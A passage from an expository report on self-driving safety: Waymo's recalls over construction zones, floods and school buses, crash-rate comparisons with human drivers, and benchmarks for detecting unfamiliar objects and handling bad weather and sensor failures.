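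Waymo's errors on freeways are harder to classify. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into pre-planned construction zones, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). On 18 May, seven more cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo says the software failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. If the software did recognise the zone, the error lay in its response. That priority makes some sense, because a car that brakes or swerves at freeway speed can cause a serious crash, but driving into a construction zone endangers the people working there.

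When Waymo reported the defect on 12 June, its only remedy was to restrict freeway driving (NHTSA, *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones*, 2026). By 29 June, all Waymo's driverless cars had new software that was better at recognising construction zones, ranked them above other hazards and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also improved its information about planned closures.

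After the repair, Waymo counted eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November it updated the software to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes, but three days later three cars entered lanes that road workers had coned off, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*. The next day a Waymo tried to overtake police officers who were holding back traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before the officers blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

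California banned Waymo from its freeways effective 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. To return, Waymo must show that its cars can safely handle such zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The company replied that the construction-zone incident involved no injuries or collision. According to Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, it then suspended freeway trips in the rest of the country, but plans to keep testing on freeways with a specialist in the car. On 19 November it filed the recall on closed lanes while still working on a remedy.

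A coned-off lane and a rolling roadblock look very different, but in both cases someone has temporarily closed a road that is physically clear. The autumn incidents suggest that Waymo's software had not learned this general idea well enough. They do not show that the June repair was useless, because Waymo has not said how many closures its cars handled correctly.

The recall on police-directed junctions followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo was following an officer's directions when something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would have remembered the instruction. Waymo completed the repair on 6 November, before filing the recall. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* reports that the federal transport department had already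 urged developers in July to stop their cars interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances.

### Wrong response: floods and school buses

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The system already had enough information to justify stopping, though sharper sensors might have estimated the depth better. The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the flaw may have existed for four years before a car came to deep water on a fast road.

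Waymo narrowed its cars' operational design domain the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from fast roads at risk of flooding. This is a sensible temporary measure, but it depends on forecasting where the water will be and doesn't change how the car responds to a flood that nobody forecast. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA noted that Waymo still had to describe the final remedy.

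School buses are much more common than floods. State laws require drivers to stop when a bus has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In Atlanta on 22 September 2025, a Waymo stopped at a bus, then drove round the front of it, near students who were getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation the following month. In the opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency judged that similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

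Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces a fault around school buses to a software update. The software includes a routine for getting out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses, which had not caused this problem before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the way. This cause has little to do with rarity. More pictures of school buses would probably not have prevented the fault, and driving with the older software did not reveal it. Waymo deployed a correction between 5 and 17 November and linked 12 traffic citations to the fault.

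The Austin school district in Texas reported five more school bus incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in such situations. The district, which had documented 19 incidents by then, asked the company to stop driving when children travel to and from school. In an email titled *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), Tanya Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply. Waymo refused the district's request, according to the district's police chief, whom Koopman quotes in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*.

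In December Waymo tested its cars with real school buses in the district, and it later said it had gathered data on various light patterns and conditions. But another violation followed on 12 January, and the district's count reached 24 (Ekbatani, 2026, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Wired reported in March 2026 that the December session had not ended the problem.

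The 12 January case helps explain why. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car stopped for the bus and sent a human remote assistant the query "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The November correction concerned a different fault, in which a car treated itself as an obstruction. Both faults led to the same violation, but they need different repairs.

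In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the school-bus incidents it had found happened after the correction was complete (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the*, 2026). Changes made after the correction may have worked, but the period since March included the summer holidays.

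Waymo changed its software to deal with school buses and closed lanes, but its cars kept making the same mistakes around both. The simplest calculations about the long tail leave out such failures, because they assume that every repair works.

### How Waymo's crash rate compares with human drivers'

Waymo's overall record is nevertheless very good. The most detailed published comparison with human drivers is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that NHTSA requires, with police-reported crashes of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. Because people do not report every crash to the police, it also adjusts the human figures for unreported injuries.

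Waymo had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or death. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure is wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare. Human drivers would have had about 13, so an 85% reduction leaves two.

Rivers notes that by autumn 2026 Waymo was claiming 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If the human rate stayed the same, people would have had about 46 such crashes in 200 million miles, and a 95% reduction would leave two or three. With two crashes, an exact Poisson calculation gives a reduction of between 84% and more than 99%. This rough estimate ignores uncertainty in the human rate, but it suggests the advantage is too large to be luck.

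Critics have better arguments against the comparison itself. Waymo's own researchers produced it, although the underlying crash reports are public. The human average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or driving old cars without modern safety equipment, so beating it does not mean matching a careful driver in a new car. A study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, found 92% fewer liability claims for bodily injury than for human drivers in general, and 90% fewer than for drivers of the latest car models. Newer cars are therefore unlikely to explain most of the difference, though the comparison still includes drunk drivers.

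The 56.7-million-mile comparison also excluded freeways, where Waymo's closed-lane incidents occurred, so it is not evidence that the cars behave safely there. It also provides little evidence about deaths, because drawing a conclusion about them would take 275 million miles even if nobody died.

Another difficulty is that incidents cluster because the cars share software. Five of the six Phoenix cars entered construction zones on the same day, and all seven Bay Area cars did so on another day. The 13 entries are therefore closer to a few events than to 13 separate ones. If a fault of this kind ever caused injuries, intervals calculated as if every crash were independent would be too narrow.

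### How a safe fleet can keep making the same mistake

Both records can be true mainly because most of the mistakes did not cause a crash. Waymo reported no collisions from the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November, so they added nothing to its crash rate. A car that passes a school bus when no child is crossing doesn't appear in the crash statistics either.

Even if such mistakes sometimes caused serious crashes, the fleet's advantage over human drivers would hardly change. Suppose the fleet drove 20 million miles during those weeks. At the human rate used above, people would have had about 4.6 serious crashes over that distance, and a fleet with 95% fewer would have had 0.23 on average. If one closed-lane incident in a hundred led to a serious crash, the 11 incidents would add 0.11 expected crashes. That would raise the fleet's total by almost half, but the fleet would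 still have about 93% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

The average also doesn't show who bears the risk. Passengers and other drivers get most of the benefit of fewer ordinary crashes, while a car that enters a closed lane endangers the people working in it. According to Koopman, when an Austin television station asked about the latest school-bus violation, Waymo answered that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers. That is about the same as the 92% reduction in the published comparison. The figure is relevant to whether Austin should have robotaxis at all, but it doesn't measure the risk to a child getting off a school bus.

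Waymo could reply that its cars should be compared with human drivers in the same situation, who are often worse than people assume. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the Austin bus during the same stop, four of them before the Waymo did. If human drivers pass stopped buses more often per encounter than Waymo's cars do, taking those cars off the road could make children less safe.

That would be a strong argument against withdrawing the fleet, but the district asked only for a pause at certain hours. Waymo accepted similar restrictions when it kept its cars away from roads at risk after the flood, and again when it suspended freeway trips. A company can stop driving in the one situation its cars handle badly and still keep most of the fleet's safety benefit.

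### What the records leave out

Incident reports rarely include the number of times the cars handled the same situation correctly, so the 24 violations in Austin might represent one bus encounter in ten or one in ten thousand. Waymo evidently has some figures of this kind, since its engineers investigated "increased rates" of cars passing school buses, according to its recall report. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage under FSD, under its other assistance features and under manual driving. Without those figures, nobody can turn Tesla's nine crashes into a rate or check the claim that FSD is ten times safer.

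Near misses are also much easier to find in some places than in others. Ekbatani explains that Austin's school district knows about so many violations because all 519 of its buses have cameras. A district without cameras would probably have recorded far fewer, even if the cars had behaved the same way. Waymo found the first incident it traced to the August release by monitoring its own fleet, and that incident led to no citation. Only the companies themselves know about most comparable events in other fleets, if anyone has noticed them.

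Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this may have led to under-reporting. An increase in reported crashes could therefore mean that the system has become worse, that people are using it more, or that Tesla has become better at finding crashes.

Companies can also withhold the cause of a crash. Two fatal crashes involved Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and Tesla redacted the reasons (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). It also redacted its filing on a crash in which a Model Y left a Missouri interstate and its driver died (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver*). Sometimes the cause is not yet settled. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck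 a child crossing the street to her elementary school in Santa Monica, leaving her with minor injuries (Education Week, 2026). Federal investigators were still examining the case in November.

Outsiders cannot tell which kind of failure occurred unless they know the cause. A car that stops abruptly on a freeway may have detected an obstacle that was not there, misclassified a shadow as a lorry, or correctly registered a fault but stopped in a dangerous place. Better training data might help with the first two, but the last requires a different rule about where to stop.

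## Experiments with objects the system was never trained on

Researchers can remove much of this doubt by building the test themselves. If they place a sofa on a road and record the perception software's output, they know that the sofa was there, that the training data contained nothing like it, and whether the software detected it.

### Why an unknown object gets a known label

Many perception networks perform semantic segmentation, which means giving every pixel of an image a class from a fixed list. A common list has 19 classes and comes from Cityscapes, a collection of labelled street images from German cities. For each pixel, the network calculates a number z for every class, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

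p(k) = e^(z_k) / Σ e^(z_j)

The probabilities always add up to 1, so some class on the list has to rank highest. Suppose the list contains only car, pedestrian and road, and the logits for a patch of sofa are 4, 1 and 0. The software labels the patch as a car with 94% confidence. Logits of −2, −5 and −6 would give the same probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, although such low values may indicate that the patch resembles none of the three classes. The 94% measures how much better "car" fits than the alternatives, so it can be high even when "car" fits poorly. As Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021) note in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, these networks tend to be overconfident even about objects new to them.

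Object detectors, which draw boxes round objects instead of labelling every pixel, can also miss an unfamiliar object such as a sofa. *Beyond Known Objects* (2026) points out that they have no explicit mechanism for handling unknown objects such as debris or fallen cargo. Annotators usually label only the listed classes, so everything else counts as background, and training penalises a detector for boxing it. Missing a sofa is worse than mislabelling it, because the vehicle will at least try to avoid a sofa labelled as a car but may drive into one the detector missed.

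### How researchers build and score the tests

Lost and Found, from 2016, shows small obstacles on German streets. Its test set has 1,203 images but only nine types of object, and it counts children and bicycles as anomalies even though Cityscapes includes them. Fishyscapes relabelled part of Lost and Found and added street images with digitally inserted objects.

Chan and colleagues built two test sets with more variety. RoadAnomaly21 has 100 internet photographs with 26 types of anomaly, including elephants, aeroplanes and a piano. RoadObstacle21 has 327 images of objects on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys, sleighs and tree stumps. They keep the labels secret, which makes it harder to tune a method to the test. CODA, from 2022, contains about 1,500 scenes selected from existing driving recordings for testing detectors. Standard detectors achieved an average recall of no more than 12.8%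 on its unusual objects.

In the segmentation tests, the software gives each pixel an anomaly score and flags pixels that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of anomalous pixels that it flags, and precision is the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. Average precision (AP) is the precision averaged over all levels of recall. A perfect method has an AP of 100%, while random scoring would give an AP equal to the share of anomalous pixels in the images. The false-positive rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that the software flags when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones.

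A method with a low FPR95 can still raise many false alarms, because normal pixels vastly outnumber anomalous ones. In Lost and Found, unknown objects fill about 0.12% of the image and the labelled normal road fills about 15%. With an FPR95 of 1.8%, a method would flag about 5,800 normal pixels and 2,400 anomalous ones per image.

Drivers and passengers notice false alarms rather than individual misclassified pixels. Software that processes 10 frames a second and wrongly reports an obstacle in 1% of them would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. Requiring the obstacle to appear in three frames in a row would reduce this to about one false alarm every 28 hours if the errors were independent. However, the errors are not independent, because a shadow that causes an error in one frame will probably cause one in the next.

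Scores on the older test sets have improved greatly. The table compares the scores Chan and colleagues measured for plain softmax confidence in 2021 with the best results listed in *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026), which come from several methods.

| Test set | AP, softmax | Best AP by 2026 | FPR95, softmax | Best FPR95 by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoadAnomaly21 | 28.0% | 96.6% | 72.0% | 2.0% |
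| RoadObstacle21 | 15.7% | 95.3% | 16.6% | 0.05% |
| Fishyscapes Lost and Found | 5.6% | 93.6% | 40.5% | 0.5% |

Two test sets from autumn 2026 are much harder. *WayPOP* (Mohan, Luz and colleagues, 2026) inserted about 670 computer models of objects, from guitars and kegs to dragons, into real Waymo recordings. Each object stays in one place while the car drives past, so it appears consistently in five cameras. The paper scored methods by panoptic quality (PQ), which falls when the software misses objects, invents them or outlines them badly. The best method scored 34.6 out of 100 on unknown objects.

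*DriveOSS* (Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues, 2026) used real objects, such as boxes, chairs, ladders and shopping carts. The researchers placed some of them on or beside the road and came across others while driving, in conditions that included night, rain and snow. The software had to find unknown objects in lidar points, sometimes with help from cameras. The lowest FPR95 was 32.7%, so even that method flagged about a third of the ordinary points as unknown.

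High scores on the older sets don't carry over to every new one. A method called RbA, described below, reached a PQ of 56.5 on an earlier set of real driving photographs but only 31.9 on the inserted objects. However, the old and new scores aren't directly comparable, because the sensors and measures differ.

### Confidence and energy scores

The cheapest approach leaves the network as it is and calculates an anomaly score from its output. One such score is 1 minus the highest softmax probability. Another is the energy,

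E = −log Σ e^(z_j)

which keeps the information that softmax discards. In the sofa example, logits of 4, 1 and 0 give an energy of −4.1, while −2, −5 and −6 give +1.9. A higher energy suggests an unknown object.

Both scores added at most a quarter of a millisecond of computing time per frame in Yan and colleagues' tests, but neither was dependable. They measured how often a randomly chosen unknown point received a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary point. Guessing would give 50%. With one lidar network, softmax confidence gave 26% and energy 38%, so the network was usually more confident about unknown objects than about ordinary ones. With another network, softmax gave 79% and energy 47%. A developer therefore can't rely on theory alone to choose a score, and would have to test it again after retraining the network.

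### Training with pasted-in objects

Developers can also show the network objects outside its known classes during training. They cut out animals, furniture and other things from a general image collection such as COCO, paste them into street scenes, and train the network to give every known class low confidence wherever a pasted object appears. They hope it will respond the same way to unfamiliar objects that were not in the training images.

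Training on unknown objects can work well. The best method in the 2021 tests, which mixed whole COCO photographs into the training data instead of pasting in cut-outs, reached an average precision (AP) of 85.5% on RoadAnomaly21, three times the figure for plain softmax. But AP is measured per pixel, so it gives most weight to large objects. When Chan and colleagues counted objects instead, requiring a reasonable overlap with the true outline, the same method missed 115 of 262 objects and reported 421 that were not there.

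The network may also learn to detect the pasting when objects are pasted into images. A cut-out from another photograph differs from the street around it in lighting and texture, and these differences make it easy to find. Experiments by Mohan and colleagues suggest that this happens. The researchers inserted the same objects with increasing realism, adding suitable lighting, then correct overlaps with other objects, then matching colours. The PQ of RbA for unknown objects fell from 38.0 to 29.9, and that of a similar method, Mask2Anomaly, from 38.4 to 24.3, while their results for known classes hardly changed. Correct overlaps also hide parts of some objects, but adding them accounted for little of the drop. Tests with crudely inserted objects therefore probably overstate how well these methods work on the road.

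Mu and colleagues tried to remove the shortcut by moving objects that already appear in Cityscapes, such as things standing on the pavement, onto the road, so that the texture was familiar and only the position was wrong. Adding about 6,000 such images to the training data raised average precision on the RoadAnomaly test from 92.1% to 94.1%. The improvement is modest, and the test consists mostly of strange objects, so it doesn't directly measure whether the network learned about position. Their method still flagged a horse-drawn carriage and some distant mountains as anomalies.

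### Mask-based methods

Scoring pixels separately tends to flag some patches of an object and miss others. Mask-based networks propose whole regions, called masks, and estimate a class for each. RbA, short for "rejected by all", flags a pixel when every known class scores low for it across all the masks. Unlike softmax, this calculation allows all the classes to score low at once.

RbA reached an AP of about 91% on both of Chan and colleagues' sets. It typically fails by rejecting ordinary things that look unusual. For example, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows a lidar version labelling tree trunks in a forest as unknown objects. In Yan and colleagues' tests, one combination of RbA with a lidar network had the highest AP, 12.6%, but an FPR95 of 100%. It ranked some unknown objects very high and others near the bottom, so any threshold that caught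 nearly all of them would also flag practically everything else.

Using features from a model trained on both images and text improves detection somewhat. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) reports that combining Mask2Anomaly with such features raised its average precision on RoadAnomaly21 by 6.4 points.

Some high scores on older datasets also depend on information that a car isn't given. The usual Lost and Found score, for example, counts only the road region, which is marked in advance. In *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) tested a method that works without masks or pasted objects, by comparing each image patch with typical examples of the known classes. Its AP was 87.5% on the road region. On the whole image, AP fell to 0.20%, hardly better than the roughly 0.12% that random scores would give, and FPR95 rose from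 1.8% to 70.5%.

The second figure may be too pessimistic. According to Chan and colleagues, Lost and Found labels only the road and the obstacles, so a correctly detected odd object on the pavement would count as a false alarm. A car can also restrict its search to the road. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a training-free method that filters detections by location. It scored about 50 points of AP higher than an earlier training-free method on the Fishyscapes version of Lost and Found. But a car has to work out where the road is, whereas the standard test uses human labels. A search limited to the road would also miss a sofa about to slide off a trailer in the next lane.

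Speed is becoming less of a problem. RbA managed about five frames a second on a data-centre chip, which is too slow for a car. De Martino and colleagues' version of PixOOD ran at 75 frames a second on a computer designed for vehicles and robots, but with lower-resolution images than in their accuracy tests on Lost and Found.

### Open-vocabulary models

Open-vocabulary models learn from images paired with text, so a developer can give them a list of class names instead of training a separate output for each class. In principle, adding "debris" or "sofa" to the list is enough for the model to recognize those objects.

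Mohan and colleagues gave five such models a list of known classes plus general terms such as "road hazard", "lost cargo" and "foreign object". Four scored a PQ of 1 or less for unknown objects. In models that propose masks, the cause is usually a filter that removes regions before the model compares them with the words. The network learned this filter from a fixed list of classes plus a "void" category for everything else, so it discards the sofa as void and never compares it with the word "debris".

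The exception, ODISE, scored 30.9. Its developers had trained it on captions instead of class labels, which seems to have helped it recognize a wider range of things as objects. But its score depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. It scored 7.7 with only the phrase "unknown object" and 23.3 with four hazard terms. On a second collection of objects, many of them hard to name, it scored 23.6 even with the full list.

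These models are therefore most useful for rare things that somebody has thought to name. A developer who knows that mattresses fall off lorries can add the word "mattress" without collecting a thousand pictures of mattresses. This is an advantage over a fixed list, but it doesn't solve the problem of objects nobody anticipated.

### Occupancy prediction

Occupancy prediction divides the space around a car into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates whether each one is filled, which lets the car avoid an object without identifying it.

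Many systems also assign each filled voxel a class, so they again struggle with objects that fit none of the known classes. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) found that such models confidently assign unknown objects to rare known classes. In one example, clothing is labelled as a bicyclist. The paper's method compares each voxel with typical examples of every class, which raised its main measure of unknown-object detection by 19 points over a low baseline. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025), by much the same team, had introduced the task with a method that rated an unknown voxel as more likely to be unknown than an ordinary one only about 65% of the time.

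It seems better to separate learning where objects are from naming them. The driving version of *LegoOcc++* (2026) learns the shape of the scene by comparing neighbouring video frames, and takes the names from a separate open-vocabulary model. If that model fails to name a sofa, the sofa can still appear in the occupancy grid.

The main weakness of occupancy prediction is small objects. *LegoOcc++* uses a common grid with voxels 40 centimetres wide. A quarter of the objects in Mohan and colleagues' first collection measure at most 51 centimetres in their longest dimension, barely more than the width of one voxel. Finer grids are harder to predict. In *An Instance-Centric Panoptic Occupancy Prediction Benchmark for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the overlap between predicted and true occupancy fell from 32.6% with 50-centimetre voxels to 15.2% with 5-centimetre voxels, partly because small position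 errors reduce the overlap more when voxels are smaller.

Objects the system was trained on can also be too small for it to recognize. On the radar benchmark in *RadarGSOcc* (2026), traffic cones, pedestrians, motorcycles and bicycles each make up less than 0.1% of the voxels, and every method scored close to zero on them. Methods get credit only when both the class and the location are right, so they may still have marked some pedestrians as occupied space. That would be enough to avoid a collision, and it would be useful if more benchmarks reported occupancy separately.

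### Ensembles and conformal prediction

An ensemble is several networks trained separately for the same task. If they disagree about a pixel, the software treats that pixel as uncertain. Monte Carlo dropout, a variant that needs less computation, runs one network several times with random parts switched off.

Neither the ensemble nor dropout did well in Chan and colleagues' tests. The ensemble reached an AP of 17.7% on RoadAnomaly21, below the 28.0% for ordinary softmax confidence, and 1.1% on RoadObstacle21. Dropout reached 28.9% and 3.7%. A likely reason is that the networks in an ensemble learn from the same data and so tend to make the same mistakes. If none of them was trained on sofas, they may all classify a sofa as a car. These results are old and better ensembles exist, but agreement among similar networks is still weak evidence that they are right.

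Conformal prediction offers a mathematical guarantee, which looks much stronger. Developers take, say, 1,000 labelled examples that the network has not trained on and calculate how badly the correct label fits each one, for instance as 1 minus the probability the network gave that label. For a 95% guarantee, they sort these values and use the 951st smallest as a cutoff. For a new example, the software returns every label whose value is at or below the cutoff. These labels will include the correct one at least 95% of the time even if the network is poor, though a poor network will produce longer lists.

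The proof assumes that the new examples come from the same distribution as the 1,000 old ones. A new city or a change in the weather breaks that assumption, and the true rate could be anything. The guarantee is also an average over all examples. If one in 10,000 contains an unknown object, the software can get every one of those wrong and its overall success rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points. The software also cannot include the correct label in its set if that label is not on its list of classes.

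Yan and colleagues found that a network's performance on known classes can change considerably between places. They tested their networks first in scenes without unknown objects and then in scenes recorded on other routes. The best network's score fell from 58% to 41%. Adding cameras to one lidar network raised its score by 13 points in the first group of scenes but lowered it by nearly 3 in the second. Developers who calibrated that system on the first group would have been confident in a design that did worse on the other routes.

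They also set each threshold on one group of scenes and applied it to another, as a developer would have to. With the best method, nearly all the points flagged as unknown were ordinary, and these false alarms replaced so many correct labels that the average score on known classes fell from 41% to 23%. Much of this is due to the method's high false-alarm rate, so the result doesn't clearly show whether a threshold set on some scenes works on others. But a car that slowed down or asked a remote assistant for help at every such alarm would make little progress.

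### From flagged pixels to driving

Most of these tests use single images, while a car gets a continuous stream. More frames should help, since an object too small to detect at 80 metres may be obvious at 30. But the car also has to recognise it as the same object from one frame to the next, which the software in the Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg failed to do. Mohan and colleagues gave tracking software perfect outlines of every unknown object, and it scored only 61.6 out of 100 for keeping their identities consistent over time and between cameras. With real detections, the best score was 25.5. All their objects were stationary, so a rolling tyre or a running animal might well be harder to track.

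The choice of objects also affects the results. Researchers can't safely drop a ladder in front of moving traffic, so they place objects on quiet roads, collect photographs from the internet or insert computer models into scenes. Nobody knows how closely these objects match what falls onto real motorways. A score on any of these test sets can show that one method is better than another, but it can't be converted into a failure rate per mile. Chan and colleagues warn against treating their benchmark as a safety guarantee.

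The scores also don't measure what a car would do. Missing a few pixels at the edge of a sofa makes no difference, but missing a thin steel bar could be fatal. Luo and colleagues tested the consequences more directly by editing hazards into real driving scenes, which gave them 3,181 test cases. The seven planning models they tested chose paths that entered the hazardous area in 78% to 92% of cases. Those figures are alarming, but each model planned only once from recorded images and could not correct its path as it came closer. The hazards were also created by an image-editing model, and a planner might respond better to real ones.

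The largest gap in these experiments is familiar objects in unfamiliar combinations. Mu and colleagues' relocated pavement objects are a start, but a traffic cone in the wrong lane is only one misplaced object. When a road worker holds a stop sign, the person, the sign and the pole all belong to Cityscapes classes. RoadAnomaly21's labelling rules would therefore count them all as normal, and a perfect anomaly detector would flag none of them.

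## Experiments with bad weather, failing sensors and deliberate deception

Even a perfect anomaly detector needs usable sensor data. In fog, or with low sun in the camera lens, an ordinary stop sign can be as hard to detect as an object rarely seen on the road. Researchers study these failures by corrupting recorded data, driving in real storms, and searching for the changes to a scene that most mislead the software.

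### How weather affects each sensor

Fog droplets scatter light. Less light from a distant car reaches the camera, and more stray light reaches it from the fog in between. The car's contrast against its background therefore shrinks with distance R as

e^(−αR)

where α is larger in thicker fog. Visibility is roughly the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains.

A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, and its near-infrared light scatters about as much as visible light. *Robo3D* (2023), a set of robustness tests for lidar software, therefore simulates an echo that shrinks as e^(−2αR), where R is the distance to the object and α is how strongly the fog weakens light per metre. If the visibility is 50 metres, a car 50 metres away keeps 5% of its contrast in the camera image but only 0.25% of its normal lidar echo. Lidar can detect very weak echoes, so it may still detect the car. However, the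 droplets also reflect part of each pulse, and if their reflection is stronger than the car's, the lidar records a point in mid-air instead of one on the car.

A typical car radar uses waves about 4 millimetres long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, so they pass through fog almost unaffected. Raindrops are closer to the wavelength, so heavy rain weakens the signal and adds clutter. The long waves also cause the coarse geometry that *ObsDriveBench* (2026) lists as radar's main limit. An antenna can separate two directions only if the angle between them is at least about the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. With a 10-centimetre antenna, the limit is 0.04 radians, or 2 metres at 50 metres, so the radar may not separate a pedestrian from a parked car beside them.

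| Condition | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog or dust | Low contrast | Weak echoes, false points | Little effect |
| Heavy rain | Drops on the lens, reflections | Weak echoes, gaps on wet road | Some weakening and clutter |
| Falling snow | Hidden objects | Blocked beams, false points | Little effect until snow covers the sensor |
| Low sun | Saturated pixels | Some noise | None |
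| Darkness | Noise and blur | None | None |

*Robo3D* also simulates less obvious lidar problems. Dark paint absorbs near-infrared light, so a black car returns fewer points than a white one. Pulses from other cars' lidars can create false points. Insects and dust on the sensor block some beams.

Cameras and lidar tend to fail together in fog, snow and dust, which weakens the protection a second sensor offers. Suppose each sensor misses 1% of obstacles in clear air and half of them in dense fog, and 1% of obstacles appear in dense fog and the rest in clear air. Each sensor then misses about 1.5% of obstacles overall. If the sensors failed independently, both would miss the same obstacle about once in 4,500 cases. Because fog affects both at once, they do so about once in 385 cases, even if their errors are independent within each kind of weather.

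### Scores on corrupted data

The simplest test adds artificial fog or noise to clean recordings and measures how far the score falls. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (2019) applied 15 corruptions to camera images, each at five levels of severity. Most later work on driving uses nuScenes, a dataset recorded with six cameras and a lidar.

Three groups have each published a different corrupted version of the nuScenes dataset under the name nuScenes-C, so scores on the three aren't comparable. The version by Dong and colleagues contains 27 corruptions of camera and lidar data, according to *RoboFusion* (2024). The version in *Robo3D* corrupts only lidar data. The version in RoboBEV, a benchmark from *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), corrupts only camera images.

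RoboBEV tested 30 camera-based models, and all of them did worse on degraded images. On a 100-point scale that combines detection with errors in position, size and speed, for example, BEVFormer fell from 51.7 on clean images to 25.2 in simulated darkness and 18.6 in snow. Motion blur cut its score to 27.0, yet hardly changed the overall distribution of pixel values. Software that checks images only for unusual brightness or colours would therefore miss some of the worst cases.

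*Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the newest results on the version with 27 corruptions. Its camera-lidar model, RoboDistill, had a mean average precision (mAP, the precision measure averaged over object classes) of 70.5 on clean data and between 68.0 and 69.0 in simulated snow, rain, fog and sunlight. An older lidar model, CenterPoint, fell from 59.3 to 43.8 in fog, and BEVFormer fell from 41.7 to 5.7 in snow.

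RoboDistill had an advantage because its image network was pretrained on the same types of corruption. On KITTI-C, a similar set based on other recordings, this pretraining raised its score in rain from 56.8 to 86.8, though on nuScenes-C the gain was under three points. Researchers using the 2019 benchmark are not supposed to train on its corruptions, because it is meant to measure how models handle unseen ones. *DepthFusion* (2025) reports an average loss of 6.7 mAP points for another camera-lidar model.

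RoboDistill's score fell most because of faults in the sensing system, not bad weather. It scored 47.3 when the lidar lost part of its field of view, 48.3 when the correction for the car's own movement was wrong, and 59.9 when the camera and lidar data were out of sync.

*Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (Zhang, Wang and Zuo, 2026) gives results for each of five levels of severity. The table shows the mAP of three models on clean data and at the worst level.

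| Model | Clean | Fog | Rain | Sunlight | Night | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D (cameras) | 34.3 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 18.7 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| CenterPoint (lidar) | 56.3 | 34.7 | 36.7 | 54.3 | 56.3 | 1.3 |
| BEVFusion (both) | 66.9 | 50.0 | 37.4 | 56.3 | 62.1 | 0.5 |

The combined model was much better than the lidar model in clear weather, but at the second-worst level of snow it scored lower, 7.0 against 11.9.

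These figures are a poor guide to how much real snow a car could handle. Averaged over all five severity levels, CenterPoint scored 27.9 in snow in this study but 55.9 in the tests by Song and colleagues, while its fog scores were almost the same, at 42.7 and 43.8. The severity levels don't correspond to a measured snowfall or visibility, so each result depends heavily on how the researchers simulated the snow. The results for simulated sunlight are also doubtful, because it nearly halved DETR3D's score but left BEVFormer's unchanged in the other study.

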